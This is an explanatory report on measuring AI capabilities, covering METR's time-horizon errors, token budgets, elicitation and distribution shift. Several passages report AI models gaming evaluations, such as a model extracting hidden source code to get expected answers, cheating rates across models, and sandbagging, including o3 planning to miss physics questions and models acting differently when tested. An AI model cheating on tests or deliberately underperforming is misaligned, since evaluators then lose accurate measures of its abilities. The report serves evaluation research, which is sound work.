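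The human times are a weak point. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In a March review of its methods, METR (2026) found that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. These errors do not average out among the tasks with the longest listed times, because those are disproportionately tasks whose length METR overestimated. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

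The people METR hires also come to each task without background knowledge, so METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert would in a familiar job. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that they take up to ten times as long.

If every estimate of how long humans take on a task is too long by the same factor, every model's time horizon is too long by that factor, and the ratio between two models' horizons is still correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found roughly this pattern. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

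The one exception would be if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The error would then change with task length and distort the trend too.

The March correction concerned the curve. METR models the success rate on a task of length t as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. With β = 1, its 50% horizon is 8 hours, and with β = 0.7, it is 14.5 hours. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

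This was a clear calibration error. It was in the analysis code and affected every model by the same rule, so METR could correct it from saved results. Although the rule was the same, the penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

The choice of curve is harder to correct for, because nobody knows which curve is right. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks. A steep logistic curve gives these failures almost no probability, so the fit produces a flatter curve. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, which leaves little data to constrain the curve for long tasks. METR showed the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

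METR tried other reasonable changes on the same model:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| After the March correction | 12 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The noise adjustment is very uncertain. METR added artificial noise to the task times, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR suspects that a handful of tasks on which the model did unusually well caused the drop on unpublished tasks. The model could also have seen the published tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

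Most of the alternatives that METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so these choices don't behave like random errors around a correct central value. But alternative curves fitted to the same data raised the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, by up to 100%. A developer worried about reliable autonomous work would have underestimated the risk by relying on the original 80% figure, even though the 50% figure was probably too high.

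Broken tasks matter more as the required success rate rises. If 2% of the tasks are faulty and impossible to complete, a perfect model scores 98%, and a tester looking for the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time might conclude that no such length exists. This is partly why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon.

### How should a test score cheating?

In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the time-horizon tasks and obtained three very different results from the same runs:

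| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run in the same agent software.

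Each way of scoring assumes something about what Sol would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it would have. Discarding them assumes the remaining runs are representative. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have helped place the curve. The two higher figures are extrapolations because they lie far beyond the longest task in the suite.

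METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. The horizon estimates could not have supported that conclusion, since a range from 11 to over 270 hours is consistent with either an ordinary advance or an enormous one.

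What counts as success should depend on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A program that passes its tests only by cheating is useless to someone who wants working software, so the run should count as a failure. In an evaluation of hacking skills, however, the cheating may itself be evidence of danger. A model that extracts protected files from its test environment has shown some ability to get around security, even if it never solved the assigned problem. Evaluators would lose that evidence if they kept only the corrected score, which counts the run as a failure.

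The usual rule also depends on detecting cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any scores. Cheating that these checks miss still counts as success. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore not a guaranteed minimum, although the usual rule is the most cautious of the three treatments in crediting the model with ability.

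A correction for cheating that works on one model may be badly wrong for another, because models differ so much in how often they cheat. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and between 75% and 78% for the Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The testing company Gray Swan found a similarly wide range in 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

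Opus 5.5's cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios was 4.1%, so one model's rate also varies from test to test. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect the rate. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that telling the model to do its own work can sometimes help. Testers would therefore have to measure cheating on the same tasks, and with the same instructions, used for the capability score. The surest remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

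*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November, reports METR's next round of measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says this round adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Human scoring leaves the model no automatic scorer to exploit, but the score then depends on how reliably people judge the work, so the grader correction becomes relevant again.

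### When a correction stops carrying over

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the outputs that somebody checked. Suppose a grader never marks a failure as a success, and it catches 95% of successes in short, plain answers but only 20% of those in long ones. If a fifth of one model's successes are in long answers, the grader's sensitivity for that model is 80%. If half of another model's successes are in long answers, the grader's sensitivity for that model is 57.5%.

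Suppose both models have a true success rate of 20% on the same prompts, and the same grader scores them. A tester who measured the grader's sensitivity on the first model and used it to correct both models' results would get the correct 20% for the first but about 14% for the second.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a way to detect this. A language model acting as a judge scores every answer, and a more expensive and more trusted source, which they call the oracle, labels a small share of them. From one system's answers, the researchers learn a function f that converts the judge's score into the label the oracle would be expected to give. The function can also take other features into account, such as the length of the answer. For each new system, they obtain a few more oracle labels and test whether

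average of (oracle label − f(judge score, other features)) = 0

If the average is compatible with zero, the old calibration carries over to the new system. If it isn't, they either recalibrate on the new system's answers or decline to report an absolute score for it. They recommend the same check for each new period, group of users or set of tasks.

They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five systems. The calibration from the base system carried over to a near-copy, to a "premium" system and to one with a reworked prompt. It failed for a system they had deliberately made unhelpful, whose scores were 0.31 too high on average. For comparison, they set one threshold so that a test could detect differences of about 0.02. All five systems answered the same prompts, so comparing test prompts with real-use prompts would not have revealed this failure.

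In 50 repetitions, none of the nominal 95% intervals around the uncalibrated judge scores contained the true value, whereas intervals from the best calibrated methods contained it about 95% of the time. When the oracle labelled only 5% of the answers, uncertainty about the calibration made up about 90% of the total variance. At that point, scoring more answers with the judge adds very little precision, and the money is better spent on trusted labels.

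This experiment used GPT-5 as the oracle, so "true value" means GPT-5's verdict. The test would not detect any mistake that GPT-5 shares with the judge. For a dangerous capability, the trusted labels would have to come from something closer to the harm, such as an expert's assessment of a laboratory protocol or a check that an exploit works.

Passing the test is also weak evidence when the sample is small. If the differences between label and prediction have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average over 100 answers has a standard error of 0.04, and the test would miss a bias of 0.05 about three times out of four. The problem is worse when misbehaviour is rare. At a true rate of 5 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 replies has a 95% chance of containing no real case, and testers then cannot tell whether the grader recognises the new model's misbehaviour. They would have to check the flagged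 replies, search specifically for misbehaviour among the unflagged ones, and repeat both steps for the next model.

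## How far does a test fall short of what the model can do?

Even with a perfect grader and sound tasks, testers would know only how often a model succeeded in the test, not how often it could have succeeded. A success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a failure may come from a lack of skill, a poor prompt, a missing tool or a token limit that ended the run too early.

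Repeating the test only helps with obstacles that vary from run to run. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some skill, and a model with the skill would succeed in 30% of independent runs. Ten failures in a row would lower that chance to about 3%. But if there is also a 50% chance that the set-up makes success impossible, for instance because the token limit is too low, the same ten failures would lower it only to 34%. A thousand more failures would only bring it down to 33%, so the tester has to change the set-up to learn more.

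*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gives a harmless example from engineering. One model, limited to 115,000 output tokens, passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, typically using up its tokens before writing anything. Doubling the limit on two of the tasks raised the result from 1 pass in 8 runs to 4 in 4. These samples are tiny, and hitting the limit doesn't by itself show that the budget was too small. The model may instead have worked so badly with the simulation tools that extra tokens would be wasted.

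### Prompts, tools and further training

Without adding a new skill, a better prompt can get the model to use one it already has, as when GPT-3 was prompted to reason in steps. Prompts can also make the model do worse. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, instructions about when to abstain conflicted with the agent software's own prompts, and accuracy fell.

Tools let a model act and see the result. For example, it can run code, read the error message and try again. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for at least half of failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool improved performance by over 10%.

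Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can stop a model from habitually refusing and teach it how to approach a type of task. Redwood Research says that removing refusals takes very few examples. Fine-tuning can also push the score too high if testers train the model on the test tasks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes keeping the training and test tasks separate for this reason. AISI was then using all these methods, along with adjusting sampling settings and breaking safeguards, and said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the most a well-motivated user could get from a model.

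Results also depend on the materials that testers supply. *CROSSPLOIT* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could show that a known security flaw also affects older versions of web software. In one configuration, the agent solved 50.4% of 127 tasks when it had a working example of the attack and a specification of its environment, but only 15.0% without them. Public examples are scarce and often don't run, so the higher figure would overstate what an attacker without a working example could do.

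### How much do larger token budgets raise scores?

The clearest measurements of this gap concern the computing budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. The software condensed the earlier part of each run so that the model could keep working beyond the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

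AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gave the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the same curve would reach 35% at 100 million. Such a curve doesn't level off below 100%, so testers can't tell the model's maximum success rate from its shape.

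*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* extended the experiment to other subjects. The researchers ran six models, three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with larger budgets than published evaluations typically use. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any was correct. The table shows the average gain across models.

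| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (12 hard maths problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

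The gain on TerminalBench is small because it is measured from a large starting budget of 7.3 million tokens. That budget corresponds to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

At 10 million tokens, the six models solved 65.7% of the TerminalBench tasks on average. When models got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, 65.8% of runs ended in success, 21.0% ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 13.2% ran out of tokens. A larger token budget could have helped only the last group, so with everything else unchanged, the success rate could not have exceeded 79.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs ran out of tokens.

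That 79.0% is the ceiling for one procedure, and the model could score higher with another. Splitting the 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts, and counting a task as solved if any attempt worked, raised the TerminalBench average from 65.7% to 72.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they weren't. Such feedback is realistic in a cyber test, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic in a test of laboratory work, where someone following a protocol may not find out for weeks.

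For cyber tasks, the researchers reused AISI's results from ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 hacking challenges. They calculated how fast each model was still improving at the 50-million-token limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The measure is the gain in success rate, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens, and a value of at least 1 counted as continued improvement. All ten models met this standard, but it is a low one. With five runs per task, each model had 355 runs, and two successes in the second half of the token budget would be enough. The results therefore suggest that the models could do more with over 50 million tokens, but they don't show how much more.

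On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. AISI says no model completed the network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The token count rose as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

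Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low token limit therefore understates progress between generations, and a correction based on an old model would be too small for a new one.

Extra tokens don't always help. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks, but each tenfold increase eventually brought smaller gains. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents were asked to train other models. On the harder tasks, they used extra tokens to refine their original strategy and did not find a better one. At that point, a different prompt or a fresh start may help more than a longer run.

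*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but that the highest-spending runs did not necessarily do best on a benchmark of defensive investigations. If that pattern holds more widely, tests with low budgets understate offensive skill more than defensive skill.

Cost gives little reason to assume that attackers will stay within a small token budget. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI reports that Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. Even at $60 a run, a task that an agent solves once in 20 attempts would cost about $1,200 per success. Evaluators face a greater expense because they need many tasks and repeats to estimate a rate, while an attacker may need only one success.

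### What users could draw out, and what deployment could unlock

When better elicitation produces a higher score, it raises the lower bound on what the model can do. To claim an upper bound, testers need an argument that nobody will get more out of the model than they did. Redwood Research divides this problem in two. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a hostile person could achieve by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model itself might do if something it encounters in deployment brings out behaviour that the test did not.

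A red team (people who attack a system to test it) stands in for hostile users. This works only if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents, which can be judged by comparing their labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model and be more skilled individually. The team doesn't have to outperform all the world's AI researchers, because it can read the same published methods that lone terrorists rely on.

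This comparison is reasonable while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. It stops being valid when someone publishes a better method after the test, because users then have a technique the red team never tried. The red team then has to rerun the evaluation. The comparison is also much weaker for a state intelligence service, which may have more people, more time and unpublished methods. Even AISI's most thorough tier of testing took only several weeks, according to its 2024 description.

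A red team of any size could miss behaviour that the model shows only in deployment. Testers can try to cover this by prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version that the developer has trained to carry out every request. The argument for relying on that version has three premises:

- The testers have listed every plausible reason for underperformance, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, a habit of imitating what a human would do, or deliberate underperformance.
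- Helpful-only training has removed most of these, because they would have shown up during that training.
- Any that remain are unlikely.

A model's aversion to harm would probably appear on many tasks, so including some dangerous ones in the training should remove it. But a model that deliberately did badly on only a few important tests might never show this behaviour in training. Testers would then need to either find evidence that such selective underperformance is unlikely or fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill itself.

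### Could a model be holding back?

To check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, Redwood Research suggests testing whether the model can devise a plan to underperform, whether its scores fall below the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind.

Each check has weaknesses. When Redwood Research wrote its analysis, it thought models could not yet sandbag in a carefully targeted way. o3's plan to get physics questions wrong counts against that view, although a plan doesn't show that a model can carry it out consistently. A fall below the trend is also ambiguous, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Looking for an odd pattern of failures works only if testers know how hard the tasks should be for a model, and nobody has a good basis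 for judging that with unfamiliar skills, such as evading a monitoring system.

Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence of what a model can do. If a score jumps after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, the model probably had most of the skill already, since so few examples are unlikely to teach something complicated. If the jump takes thousands of examples, the model may have learned the skill during fine-tuning. Testers can partly separate these explanations by fine-tuning a weaker model on the same examples.

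If the score stays low, the model may lack the skill, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out. According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

With few tasks, even the first condition may not hold. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training and leave the other five for testing. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task will be in the test set, in which case training will never penalise the behaviour.

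The training signal can also be too weak. If people write the example solutions, the model may learn to work at a human level or in a human way when it could do better. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying the humans might have made them worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, avoids this problem, but it can only reward strategies that the model tries, so it never rewards the best strategy if the model avoids it. Supervisors can help by suggesting strategies, but only if they can think of them and can tell whether the model has seriously tried them.

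Some researchers worry that an advanced model could stop its own training from changing it. Redwood Research is more concerned about ordinary failures, such as having too few examples. Developers can look for these by building a model that hides a skill and checking whether fine-tuning recovers it. If it does, that is evidence that the method works on skills somebody already knows the model has. It is weaker evidence about underperformance that arises in some other way, and no evidence about skills that nobody has managed to bring out.

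### Calibration error or deployment shift?

Each of these obstacles can cause either a calibration error or a deployment shift, depending on how testers define the target. In May 2026, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to tasks that resemble AISI's own, run in AISI's set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task. If the target is performance under those conditions, users who use more tokens create a deployment shift. But the token limit causes a calibration error if someone reads 16 minutes as the model's best performance.

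To classify a shortfall, testers first need to write down which resources "truth in test" assumes, including the tokens, tools, materials and methods. Then they can apply this rule:

1. If the testers could have removed the shortfall using only those resources, it is a calibration error.
2. If they would have needed something more, and the users in the target will have it, the shortfall is a deployment shift.
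3. If those users won't have it either, there is no error for this target.

The table applies the rule to users who have the extra resources. "Best performance" means the highest performance anyone could get from the model with the methods known at the time of the test.

| Cause of the low reading | "Truth in test" is one stated set-up | "Truth in test" is best performance |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit of 2.5 million | Deployment shift | Calibration error |
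| A tool in the set-up doesn't work | Calibration error | Calibration error |
| Users write better prompts | Deployment shift | Calibration error |
| Someone invents a better method after release | Deployment shift | Deployment shift |
| The model holds back only in tests | Deployment shift | Calibration error |

The last row follows because a model that holds back really has a low success rate in the stated set-up. Its hidden skill is part of what the test was supposed to measure only under a definition based on best performance.

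A correction for token limits estimated on older models won't carry over to newer ones, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The safest approach is to run each new model at several token budgets and report its score at each.

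## What changes between testing and real use, and how is the change measured?

A larger token budget is only one way in which real use can differ from a test. The overall success rate is a sum over types of task:

success rate = sum over task types of (share of attempts × success rate on that type)

In an invented example, 80% of the test tasks are routine, and the model succeeds on 10% of them. The other 20% rely heavily on tools, and the model succeeds on 60% of those. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. After release, half of all attempts are tool-heavy, and better tools raise success on them to 70%. The success rate in use is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%, although even a flawless test would have given 20%.

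Both the shares of each task type in the sum and the success rates on each type have changed. Statisticians call the first change covariate shift and the second conditional shift. The other differences between testing and use change the shares, the success rates, or both.

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Users attempt more tool-heavy tasks | Shares |
| Success on a given task | The target network now has active defenders | Success rate |
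| Tools and permissions | The agent can now write to a company's code | Success rate, often shares too |
| Users and their persistence | People retry 30 times instead of 3 | Success per user, often shares too |
| Safeguards | A filter blocks some requests | Both |
| Changes during use | The system keeps notes from earlier sessions | Both, and they keep moving |

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test also belongs in the second row, because its success rate changes while the task stays the same.

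Tools and permissions matter for propensity as well as capability. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) treats them as "affordances", separate from both, because they make particular actions possible without changing the model's general traits. An agent that tends to overstep its instructions does little damage in a sealed test environment, but it can be dangerous once it has permission to change live systems.

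Danger can rise when users make more attempts, even if the success rate per attempt stays the same. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, about 6% of people who try 3 times will succeed at least once, compared with 45% of people who try 30 times. A forecast that is accurate for a single attempt can therefore be badly wrong about the share of users who succeed.

With safeguards on, the success rate is the share of attempts that get through multiplied by the success rate among those attempts. Testers who switched the safeguards off still need to measure success on the requests that get through. They can't just multiply their result by the filter's pass rate, because disguising a request may get it past the filter but also make the model's answer less useful.

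### Reweighting the test to match real use

If only the mix of tasks differs, the old test results are still usable. Testers multiply each result by a weight, the task type's share in use divided by its share in the test. In the example, routine tasks get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and tool-heavy tasks get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The reweighted success rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 60% = 35%. This is what the rate in use would have been with the old tools. The reweighted rate misses the last 5 points because reweighting assumes that success on each task type stays the same. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses the same assumption in its formula for deployment-weighted scores.

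Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 80 routine and 20 tool-heavy tasks, the standard error of the 35% estimate is 5.7 percentage points, because the 20 tool-heavy tasks get half the weight. A test with 50 tasks of each type would have a standard error of 4.1 points.

The method needs overlap, meaning that every type of situation that occurs in use must also occur in the test. If a type is missing, its weight requires dividing by zero, and the test leaves its success rate unknown, anywhere from 0% to 100%. If that type makes up 1% of real use, the uncertainty in the overall rate spans one percentage point. That hardly matters when the overall rate is 35%, but if the tested rate of some misbehaviour is 0.1%, the rate in use could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times as much. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI reduces this problem by drawing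 its test situations from recorded conversations.

Even after release, developers may lack the results they need to check a forecast. They learn about some failures from user reports or automatic flags, but the cases they never hear about may differ from those they do. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where employers observe job performance mainly for the people they hired. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) offers an estimator that corrects for a changed mix of cases and selectively observed results at the same time, but leaves its extension to language models for future work.

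### Differences that the weights miss

Real tasks aren't sorted into types, so researchers usually estimate the weights from a description of each task, such as a language model's numerical representation of the task's text. The weights don't correct for differences the description leaves out.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, used GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of school competition problems, to predict its performance on altered versions of the problems. Some alterations changed only surface details such as the numbers, while others changed the logic. They adjusted the predictions with a "doubly robust" method, which combines reweighting with a model that predicts the result on each problem, and which works if either part is correct. The adjusted predictions were still too high for both kinds of altered problem,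 and the gap was larger when the logic had changed.

Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems during training, which would make its results on them unusually good. For a dangerous capability, overstating the model's skill would at least be a cautious error, but a test on unfamiliar tasks could understate it.

The experiment also showed that checks for overlap can miss important differences. When Lin and colleagues used older, simpler language models to represent the problems, the originals and the versions with different logic overlapped almost perfectly in most cases. With GPT-4.1's own representation, they differed greatly. An apparent match between test tasks and real tasks may therefore mean only that the comparison software can't detect how they differ.

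Lin and colleagues propose a limit on the bias that hidden differences can cause:

bias ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Here σ is the typical error in predicting individual results, and ν measures how unequal the weights are. Testers can estimate both from data. C_Y describes how much of the remaining variation in results the hidden features could explain, and C_D describes how much they would add to the difference between test and use. ρ describes how closely those two effects go together. In the example, σ is about 0.35 and ν is 1.25. If the other three multiply to 0.1, the hidden bias could be about 4 points. The 0.1 is an assumption, but testers can get a sense of plausible values by leaving out features they do have and seeing how much the results change.

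Some of the best evidence on how large hidden differences are in practice comes from social science. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites had repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses. They used the results at one site to predict those at another, adjusting for participants' characteristics such as age, gender, education and political views. The prediction intervals contained the actual results less often than they should have, even though the sites had tried to run the same experiments.

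Jin and colleagues put the visible and hidden shifts on a common scale and found that the hidden shift was often smaller. Intervals that used the visible shift as a limit on the hidden shift had about the right coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals. They restrict this finding to differences that arise from many small causes with no adversary involved. It might hold for a model's misbehaviour in ordinary conversations from one month to the next. It offers little reassurance about misuse, because attackers look for the situations in which the model is most useful to them.

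### Splitting a change into its parts

Once results from real use exist, developers can ask why they differ from the test. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, designed a method for ordinary prediction models that carries over directly. It relies on a shared mix, an artificial distribution that gives most weight to tasks common in both the test and real use. Only on such tasks can anyone compare success under the two sets of conditions. The total change then has three parts:

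- **Towards the shared mix:** success under test conditions on the shared mix, minus success under test conditions on the test mix.
- **Success on shared tasks:** success in use on the shared mix, minus success under test conditions on the shared mix.
- **Towards tasks rare in testing:** success in use on the mix in use, minus success in use on the shared mix.

These steps estimate the parts, with figures from the invented example:

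1. Average the results in the test and in use. This gives 20% and 40%.
2. Train a classifier to guess whether a task came from the test or from use. With equal numbers from each, the probability that a task came from use is 0.5/1.3 = 38% for routine tasks and 0.5/0.7 = 71% for tool-heavy ones.
3. Weight each test result by the probability that its task came from use, and each result from use by the probability that its task came from the test. Both samples now represent the same shared mix, 68% routine and 32% tool-heavy.
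4. Average the weighted results. This gives 25.9% under test conditions and 29.0% in use.
5. Subtract along the path from 20% to 25.9%, 29.0% and 40%. Before rounding, the three differences add up to 20 points.

The move towards the shared mix accounts for 5.9 points, better success on shared tasks for 3.2, and the move towards tasks rare in testing for 11.0. The changed mix therefore accounts for 16.8 points and the better tools for 3.2.

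Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data, using shifts whose causes they knew. They trained models to predict whether a person had a job, then applied them to a different population. The table shows how many points of lost accuracy the method assigned to each part.

| Shift | Towards the shared mix | Outcomes on shared cases | Towards cases rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education unrecorded | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
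| People up to 25 only, to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

People in Maryland have more education on average, so people who looked identical in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, the remedy was to collect data on all ages, because there were no older people in the data to reweight. When the data included some older people but too few, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

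The split between a change in the mix of cases and a change in outcomes on shared cases depends on how the data describe each case. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images, each of which lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer images. For an ordinary classifier, nearly all of the loss appeared as a change in the mix of images. For a classifier trained to represent old and new images similarly, 5.3 points of the loss appeared as a change in outcomes on shared images. Similarly, if testers in a capability evaluation record only "cyber task" and not which tasks are tool-heavy, the entire rise from 20% to 40% will look like better performance on the same type of task.

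The method requires graded results from real use, so it can't forecast them. It also handles only two settings at a time and fails if they share no tasks. Its definition of the shared mix is one of several reasonable choices. Taking the smaller of the two shares for each task type would attribute 2.9 points to the better tools instead of 3.2. Cai and colleagues found that their broad conclusions did not depend much on this choice.

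### The answer depends on the order

There is a simpler way to split the change, which is to alter one thing at a time:

| Order | Path | Mix | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 20% → 35% → 40% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Tools first | 20% → 22% → 40% | 18 points | 2 points |

Better tools add 10 points to the success rate on tool-heavy tasks. This raises the overall success rate by 2 points when those tasks make up 20% of attempts and by 5 points when they make up 50%. The disputed 3 points are the difference, which arises only when both the tools and the task mix change (30% × 10 points). More data won't settle which change to attribute them to.

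Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average each change's effect over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. Here the mix would get 16.5 points and the tools 3.5. The shares always add up to the total, and no change gets an advantage from its place in the order. But the calculation grows quickly with the number of changes. Six changes have 720 possible orders, and averaging over them requires the success rate under each of 64 combinations. Zhang and colleagues estimate these rates by reweighting, which again needs overlap. AI developers can often do better by running the combination they care about, such as the new tools on the old tasks.

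Averaging over orders still doesn't identify a cause. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts one quantity from another. In one case the first quantity causes the second, and in the other the second causes the first. A shift in the causal quantity increases the model's average error by exactly the same amount in both cases, but the correct explanation differs. They conclude that attribution requires knowing how the data arose.

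For the invented example, this means asking why users attempted more tool-heavy tasks. If they would have done so anyway, withdrawing the better tools would lower the success rate from 40% to 35%, so the tools account for 5 points. If the better tools led users to attempt those tasks, withdrawing them might return the rate to 20%, so the tools would account for all 20 points. A developer who is considering the upgrade in advance and is confident that the mix will stay at 80/20 should expect a gain of 2 points. Each of these figures is the effect of adding or withdrawing the tools under a particular assumption about the task mix, whereas the 3.5 points in a claim that "the tools caused 3.5 points of the increase" is not the effect in any of these cases.

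### How far could a changed mix move the rate?

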